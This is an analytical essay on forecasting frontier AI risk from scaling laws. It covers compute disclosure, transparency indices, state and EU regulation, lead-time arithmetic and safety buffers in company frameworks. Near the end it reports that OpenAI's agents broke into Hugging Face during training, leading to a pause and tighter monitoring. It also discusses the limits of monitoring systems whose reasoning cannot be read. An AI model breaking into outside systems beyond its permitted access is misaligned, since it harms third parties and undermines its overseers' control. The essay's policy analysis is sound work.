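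OpenAI disclosed even less when it introduced reasoning models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute the model uses to think before answering in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed the numbers from them. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them.

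### What outsiders could reconstruct

The philosopher Toby Ord calculated the slopes of the two lines in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He used the tick marks, which show the range of a logarithmic axis even without numbers, to establish that both compute axes cover almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with training compute and from about 20% to 80% with thinking compute, so a tenfold increase adds about 17 percentage points in training and 30 in thinking. At the training rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute.

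When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a second chart, which used another version of AIME and covered a 10,000-fold range of compute, with o3 accounting for the last factor of ten. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15 to 16 points per tenfold increase, which is close to Ord's estimate from the first chart. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly reasoning training alone. If the axis included pretraining, the earliest version of o1 on the chart, which used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, would have been very unlikely to score about 25%, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from barely pretrained models.

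The total was harder to estimate because neither chart gives a single figure in FLOP. Epoch AI looked for indirect evidence from three reasoning models whose developers had disclosed more.

| Model | Estimated compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 10^23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

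The highest estimate is at least 6,000 times the lowest, although all three models did well on tests. The Nvidia and Microsoft models had first learned from other reasoning models' output, so they may be a poor guide to what o1 required. Epoch AI also considered Dario Amodei's remark in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, but it could not tell whether he meant a particular model. It concluded that o1, and most likely o3, had used less compute for reasoning training than the largest training runs of any kind, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP, though the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude.

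Outsiders could therefore read the slope of the curve from the charts, but not where o3 was on it. If o3's reasoning training had used 10^22 FLOP, OpenAI could have increased that compute tenfold four times before reaching 10^26. If it had used 10^25, OpenAI could have done so only once. A forecaster outside the company could not tell which case was true without the original axis values.

Ord had to make further assumptions to say anything about later models. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on two tests, which he took as consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A better training recipe could have produced the same difference. Because other leading companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, he also assumed that their methods scaled no better. He knew of no OpenAI training curve for any test except AIME, so the charts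 gave no direct evidence about dangerous abilities.

### What companies have disclosed since

DeepSeek's paper on R1 disclosed much more, including a chart of accuracy against training steps, but Epoch AI still had to use an outside estimate of R1's compute. The fullest disclosure is the paper by Khatri and colleagues, largely a Meta project, which gives the formula for the S-shaped curve, the fitting method and the compute in GPU-hours. But it describes research runs, not the training of a commercial model.

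Meta published less about its own product. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, to reach the same abilities. For reinforcement learning, it shows scores on the training problems rising log-linearly and scores on unseen tasks rising smoothly. But it plots these scores against training steps rather than compute, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers. Meta reports that on some tests the answers grew longer, then shorter, then longer again. According to the news article *Life After Llama*, Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods.

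In October, Meta released the weights of a related model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, each trillion tokens of training would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so an outsider who knew the number of tokens could estimate the total training compute. Reproducing the curve would also require the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe.

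*Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of a larger successor, includes a plot comparing scores on tasks that Meta targeted in the later stages of training with scores on tasks it did not target, at several levels of reasoning effort. The new model does better on the untargeted tasks than its predecessor's trend would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. A forecaster using only the old trend would have underestimated these scores, and the plot gives no compute figures for fitting a better trend.

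Outside researchers can test the general shape of such curves on their own models. Cheng and colleagues did this for the log-linear law, which they credit partly to Meta. But they point out that an S-shaped curve typically plateaus only late in training, which takes far more compute than most groups have. So the companies with the most compute may be the only ones that can see where a method levels off.

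### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main model. Nine of these concern compute, including the total amount used in the final training run, the hardware and the energy consumed.

| Company | Model | Compute items disclosed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
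| OpenAI | o3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. The developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it. About half the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier years. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model.

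Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although this partly reflects stricter criteria. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. Some stopped releasing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5.

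Even a perfect score would not give outsiders a forecast, because none of the 100 items is a scaling law or a prediction for a future model. The closest item is a roadmap of upcoming models or products, which nine companies provided. Model cards and system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside their models, mostly describe tests of a finished model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

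### How much hidden know-how matters

If public scaling laws and a rough estimate of compute were enough to predict a model's abilities, secrecy about methods would do little harm. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested something close to this using 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They fitted

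ln(y/(1 − y)) = b + β·log10(C) + t + d + e

where y is the score on a broad knowledge test, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The term t is the effect of the release period, d the effect of the developer, and e whatever remains for the individual model. The constants b and β come from the fit. Since β is about 0.79, a developer effect of d does as much good as multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). Microsoft's effect of 1.41 is worth about 60 times the compute of the small developers used for comparison, and DeepSeek's is worth 2.3 times.

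At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used for the best models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, which outweighed differences in technique. Technique mattered much more among smaller models. Even within one company, after adjusting for compute and release period, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute about 41 times more effectively than those near the bottom.

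The frontier result is somewhat reassuring, but it is weakest for the most secretive companies. Mertens and colleagues had to use a website's estimates of compute for large closed models. OpenAI's effect was 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so its know-how could plausibly have the same effect as multiplying compute by anything from 1.4 to 80. The general pattern held when they excluded the models with estimated compute, but this exclusion also removed many of the models that matter most here. They also excluded reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering.

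A new paradigm would also start with small models, where the study found that technique matters most. An outsider who knew only how much compute an early system used could therefore badly misjudge it. Meta worked for nine months on its pretraining recipe to achieve a tenfold gain in efficiency with Muse Spark, and a curve based on Llama 4 would not have predicted that gain.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the private forecast

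Companies probably withhold scaling results mainly because of competition. Rivals could use a curve with numbers to decide how much to spend and predict what they would get for it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that companies see compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold information about it. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought, but it did not explain why its charts lacked numbers. Some companies also cite security.

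Publication could also spread a dangerous method. This concern applies especially to Byrnes's scenario, where tens of thousands of groups could afford the dangerous run. They would all learn of the danger from a published law, but they would also learn that the method was worth trying. A company could publish the forecast without describing the method, but even this would encourage imitators. OpenAI published charts without numbers, and DeepSeek still released a comparable model about four months later, although it may already have been working on one.

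Arguably, the developer's private forecast is enough. The developer decides whether to start the large run, has the full scaling curve instead of a reconstruction, and can stop without revealing its method to anyone else. If only one company were close to a dangerous system and it took its own forecast seriously, publication might add little.

Fewer people can check a private forecast. Other groups found the errors in the first language-model and mixture-of-experts laws only because those laws were public. If a company had kept such a law private, only its own staff could have found the error, and rivals working on the same method would have had no warning of it.

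A company may not act on its forecast either. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared before New York's city council in October 2026. None could clearly state the risk of catastrophic harm or promise to automatically block the release of any model that had not passed independent safety tests.

### What governments and evaluators can obtain

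The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that do commit to defining tiers of risk and estimating when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties to the EU's AI Office.

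A company could base this estimate on a scaling law, but the Code also allows a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it does not require a separate curve for a new training method. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025.

The American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which could reveal something about unreleased systems. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with revenue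 above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law appears to require a scaling forecast for new or existing training methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois (where the act starts in 2027) as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and New York exempts these reports from its public records law.

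The compute thresholds could also miss a new paradigm altogether. Byrnes's estimate for a human-level system, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is 1/5,000 of New York's threshold and 1/500 of the EU's. The small runs that would reveal the scaling curve would use even less compute. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state, where researchers might well try a new method first. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* recommends that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation, data and the compute that models use while answering, instead of relying so heavily on pretraining compute.

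Outside evaluators usually test a model that already exists. Apollo Research, for example, tested a version of Muse Spark shortly before its release. Evaluators could plot the results of successive models and look for a trend, but to draw a scaling curve, they would also need to know how much compute each model used. Only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risk.

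張 reports that a new state research centre in New York will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. It will bring together more than 80 researchers and use a publicly supported computing network. If the centre had a company's training recipe, it could perhaps rerun small experiments and check a forecast, but the law does not appear to entitle it to the recipe.

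If companies disclosed scaling results confidentially to a regulator, that would address much of the concern about helping competitors and some of the concern about spreading dangerous methods. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States could share scaling forecasts the same way if a law required companies to submit them.

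## How much lead time and safety margin remain

Even if a scaling forecast reaches a regulator or a rival company, they need time to act on it. Lead time is the time between a usable forecast and the first system at the dangerous scale. If the compute used for a new paradigm grows at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate it as

lead time = ln(C_danger/C_small)/ln(g) − d

where C_danger is the training compute at which a system becomes dangerous and C_small is the compute of the paradigm's largest run so far. The growth factor g is how many times larger the biggest run gets each year, and d is the delay, counted from the C_small run, before anyone has a usable forecast.

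### How long a thousandfold gap lasts

If a paradigm's largest training run would need 1,000 times as much compute to be dangerous, and a good forecast exists from the start, the lead time depends on how fast compute grows. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that total training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the lead time would be about five years. But OpenAI's compute for reasoning training grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Three such increases make a factor of 1,000, so at that rate the lead time would be one year.

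The estimated growth rate of total compute has since risen slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at 5 times a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6 times. That gives a lead time of 4.3 years, with a range of 3.9 to 5.0. The table adds two measures of the supply of computing power.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to cover a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
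| Reasoning training, at the rate from o1 to o3 | 1,000 times | 1.0 year |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 4.3 years |
| Largest single data center | 3.3 times | 5.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 7.5 years |

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it, and this could stop within a few years. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year and the gap would last 5.4 years, unless developers compensated with more chips.

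Better recipes close the gap sooner, because they lower the compute at which a system becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that rate, the gap would last 3.1 years. If AI doubled the rate of AI progress, which is the scenario Anthropic uses the example to explain, the yearly factor would be 81 and the gap would last 1.6 years.

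The delay d can use up much of this time. The first checked scaling law for reasoning models appeared 13 months after their debut. If the models had been scaled up a thousandfold at the o1-to-o3 rate, outsiders would have received the law a month after the scale-up finished. If growth had been fivefold a year, they would have received it 3.2 years before the finish, or a little over six months before it with the median lag of 45 months.

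The range of a reliable forecast also limits the lead time. If that range is a factor of 100, as in the games Zheng and colleagues studied, nobody can make a reliable forecast until the largest run is within a factor of 100 of the dangerous scale. The lead time is then at most 2.9 years at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one, however early the first small runs were.

### Why a new method can grow quickly at first

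A thousandfold increase in a year can cost little if the new method starts as a small part of total training. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei wrote that reasoning training was at a "crossover point", meaning that it was powerful but still early on its scaling curve, so companies could make large gains quickly. They were spending little on the reinforcement-learning stage and were working to raise this to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

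Ord calculated how much such increases raise total training compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The table extends this arithmetic. Its last column shows how long each increase in total compute would take at a growth rate of 5 times a year, assuming that pretraining compute stays the same.

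| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute | Time at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09 times | under 1 month |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 times | 4.5 months |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 times | 13 months |
| 10 to 100 | 9.2 times | 17 months |

A company whose overall budget is growing normally can scale up a new method very fast, but only for a while. At xAI, the fast period for reasoning training seems to have lasted less than a year. Ord points to a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after OpenAI released o1. The chart suggests that reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pretraining.

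Regulators who watch total compute could easily miss the fast period. In the first two rows of the table, compute spent on the new method grows a hundredfold while total compute only doubles.

The lead time therefore depends on how the dangerous scale compares with what companies already use. In an invented example, the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and this figure grows fivefold each year. A new method starts at 10^25 FLOP and becomes dangerous at 10^28. If its compute grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with the largest runs after about nine months, at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. From then on it can grow only as fast as they do, so the remaining factor of six takes another 13 months. The full thousandfold increase takes about 22 months. If the method had instead started at 10^23 FLOP and become dangerous at 10^26, it would have reached the dangerous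 scale in 12 months, before catching up with the largest runs.

### Did cheap reinforcement-learning scaling end?

In October 2025 Ord forecast that a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he revised this to one or two more jumps, from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

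Part of Ord's case was that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He estimated that it takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match one step between GPT generations, each of which had used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Companies had already made roughly one such increase while at most doubling the total cost of training, but the next would multiply that cost by about a million. Ord calculated that for a system like Grok 4, the next increase would take five years of the world's electricity production.

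Models kept improving after the forecast. In January 2026 the industry analysts SemiAnalysis wrote that scaling up reinforcement learning was still producing major improvements. They reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so all the gains over 18 months had come from later training. The following month, Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning was still scaling smoothly. As of November 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

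This counts against the idea that progress would soon slow, though not necessarily against Ord's claim about cost. None of these sources shows how much reinforcement-learning compute the newer models used. The index also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from better pretraining, better recipes and longer thinking. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, which gave it another way to improve its models.

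Reinforcement learning now seems to account for a large share of training compute, as Ord's arithmetic implies. Digital Applied reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used 20 times more reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than for the previous version. This training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

In February 2026, Epoch AI disputed the poor returns. Ord's slopes came from only a few data points, and companies had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied training tasks have probably steepened the curve since then.

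Ord's forecast looks right so far about compute costs but wrong about progress slowing. The part about costs is somewhat reassuring for lead time, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in its compute takes about a year of ordinary growth instead of four months. But a forecaster who had used the old slope to predict the next systems' capabilities would probably have underestimated them.

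### Computers that already exist

The growth rates above apply only if a developer increases compute gradually. A company that already has enough chips could go straight from a small run to a dangerous one. The lead time would then be the length of that run plus any wait before it started.

The largest data centers are now big enough for very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the record was about 80,000 in August 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that capacity, the whole of Colossus 2 could do the following:

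| Training run | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 13 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.5 months |

A thousandfold jump from 10^23 FLOP would therefore leave less than three days of lead time, and one from 10^25 FLOP would leave more than eight months. But a new method might not run efficiently on so many chips, and a company would rarely give it a whole site. The run at 10^26 FLOP would take 26 days on a tenth of the site. If a brain-like system needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, the size of the site would hardly matter.

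Developers can also test a model during training and stop if they see danger. This helps less if the planned run goes well beyond the dangerous scale, because the model reaches that scale early. A 90-day run with ten times the dangerous compute passes it on about day 9. A partly trained model may also perform worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models, so an early test could lead developers to underestimate the danger.

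Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that if somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough existing hardware to train models the size of a human brain. He expects companies to avoid such bets while language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried out ideas they already had. Forecasters might then have only those few months to measure a new paradigm's scaling curve.

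He also roughly estimates when the paradigm might arrive. Large language models are about nine years old, and he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something tends to last about as long again as it already has. This gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. The estimate relies on one past interval, so it is weak evidence, but it shows why a short lead time could matter soon.

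Companies tend to test at small scale before they commit money. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, including experiments at various scales. A company would want such experiments even more for an unfamiliar method, since settings that work for small models might not carry over to large ones. A thousandfold jump in compute would also be unusual. The steps between early GPT generations were about a hundredfold, and Cursor says it is using Colossus 2 to train a new model from scratch with 10 times more total compute.

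But testing doesn't have to take long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. A company with 1 million could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. It would also mainly be testing whether the larger model was worth paying for, and it could do that without knowing where the danger starts.

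If the dangerous scale is beyond any existing site, the time needed to build a larger one adds some warning. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Under the same assumptions as before, a nine-month run there would use about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A system that needed 10^29 FLOP would require a larger site, unless a developer combined several sites or got more computation out of each chip.

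### What a small error costs in compute

A developer that wants to stop before reaching danger has to allow for errors in the forecast. The safety margin is the gap between the compute at which it stops and the compute at which it expects danger, relative to the size of those errors. A small error on the vertical axis of a scaling plot can be a large error in compute.

In the invented example of an old and a new paradigm, the new paradigm's exponent was 0.08 and the curves crossed at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Forecasters who estimated the exponent at 0.07 would have put the crossing at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 860 times too high, and those who estimated it at 0.09 would have put it at 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 29 times too low.

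A small measurement error can noticeably change the forecast. Suppose forecasters estimate the exponent from only two runs, at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and measure the second loss 1% too high. They would get an exponent of 0.078 and put the crossing at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the correct value. In the study of diffusion language models by Wang, He and colleagues, predicted losses were off by 1.1% at an extrapolation ratio of only three.

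It is especially hard to predict where two shallow curves will cross, and easier to predict when one curve will reach a fixed level. The new paradigm's reducible loss falls to 1.0 at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Forecasters who used an exponent of 0.07 would have predicted 6.5 × 10^24, which is seven times too high, compared with 860 times too high for the crossing. A developer that knew the dangerous level of loss could therefore work with a much smaller margin than one that waited for the new paradigm to overtake the old.

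The same conversion works for the game forecasts in Zheng and colleagues' study if each error in Elo is divided by the points gained per tenfold increase in compute. In StarPilot, the error was 80.2 points and the gain per tenfold increase was 241, so the error equals 0.33 of a tenfold increase, or a factor of about 2.2 in compute (10^0.33). The table includes the forecasts at both scales tested in the study.

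| Forecast | Error in compute | Effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented crossing, exponent read as 0.07 | 860 times | too late |
| Invented crossing, exponent read as 0.09 | 29 times | too early |
| StarPilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1.5 times | too early |
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 1.6 times | too late |
| StarPilot, 10^19 FLOP | 2.2 times | too early |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2.3 times | too early |

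A warning that comes too late is more harmful than one that comes too early, because the developer passes the dangerous scale while still expecting to be safe. A premature warning can still lead a company to stop for no reason, and people may ignore the next one.

The two largest errors in the games were on the safe side, but the Craftax law gave a late warning at 10^18 FLOP and an early one at the next scale, so a developer couldn't assume that its errors would always be safe. The conversion to compute also assumes that the fitted slope still holds. If the Craftax rating kept rising at the slower rate seen over the last tenfold increase in compute, reaching the predicted rating would take 6.6 times more compute, not 2.3.

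A growth rate converts an error in compute into an error in time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about six months. At the o1-to-o3 rate, it equals about six weeks. An error of a factor of 860 equals 4.2 years at the slower rate and almost a year at the faster one, and it would use up nearly all of a thousandfold gap.

### Longer thinking can use up the margin

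A safety margin in training compute may shrink after release, because users can let a model think for longer. Ord estimates that tripling the compute a reasoning model uses for thinking improves its performance about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If a developer stops reinforcement learning at a tenth of the compute it considers dangerous, a user who pays for three times as many tokens could get roughly the performance the developer was trying to avoid.

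This estimate rests on the same few charts, and Epoch AI points out that a model can't do some tasks, however long it thinks, without more reinforcement learning. But where longer thinking does help, it quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, three times as much thinking would cost the same as the original amount within about six to eight months.

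For a new paradigm, a developer would want to forecast how dangerous a system would be with as much thinking time as users could afford, both at release and a year or two later.

### Buffers in company safety frameworks

The two leading company safety frameworks, where one would expect to find safety margins, tie safeguards to what a system can do, not to an amount of compute. Anthropic's policy lists thresholds such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release if a model reaches a "High" threshold, and during development if it reaches a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

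This makes sense for a new paradigm, because nobody would know in advance how much compute was dangerous. But the company then has to notice the ability in time. Anthropic writes that it can't yet be highly specific about which evaluations will show that a system has passed a threshold, or which safeguards the system will then need. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI that automates research.

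The size of the buffer depends partly on how often the company checks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal ones it decides could pose significant extra risk. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 between reports. At the o1-to-o3 rate, the factor is 5.6 to 32. The company can test more often than it reports, but outsiders would see the results only at these intervals.

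Safeguards also take time to build and may not be ready when a company needs them. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that if this happened, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The current version includes a roadmap of safety work, but Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes such a delay in unusual detail. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have critical cyber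 abilities. Eleven days later, a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller versions. A company can therefore create lead time by pausing, and may use small runs to decide whether to continue. But OpenAI paused because of an incident and evidence about a model it was already developing, not because of a prediction from a scaling curve.

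A new paradigm could take longer to secure. OpenAI's monitoring examines a model's actions, its internal activity and any reasoning it makes available. A different kind of system might produce no readable reasoning, and researchers would need time to find out which internal signals mattered. The right tests might not exist either. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's existing tests missed even in a language model, one trained to work for long periods. The company paused access and built new tests and monitoring before allowing limited use again.

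A developer could combine these delays with the forecast's error to estimate how far below the predicted danger to stop. The buffer B is the predicted dangerous compute divided by the compute at which the developer should start to act:

B = F·g^T

Here F is the factor by which the warning could be late, and T is the time in years until the company has noticed the problem and built its safeguards. Suppose T is half a year, with three months until the next evaluation and three months to build safeguards. The first error below is as large as the largest error in the games, but in the dangerous direction, and the second comes from the invented crossing.

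| Growth in compute | Growth in six months | Buffer if the warning is 2.3 times late | Buffer if it is 860 times late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.2 times | 5 | 1,900 |
| 10 times every four months | 32 times | 73 | 27,000 |

A company prepared to stop completely while it built safeguards could use a smaller buffer, because its compute would not grow during that time, though its competitors' compute might.

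The buffer also has to fit within the range over which the forecast is reliable. If that range is a factor of 100, the largest run the forecast is based on must use at least a hundredth of the predicted dangerous compute. With a buffer of 5, the company could then increase its compute about twentyfold after that run before it had to act. With a buffer of 73, it could increase it by less than 40%. With a buffer of 1,900, it would have to act before it had done the runs the forecast depends on.
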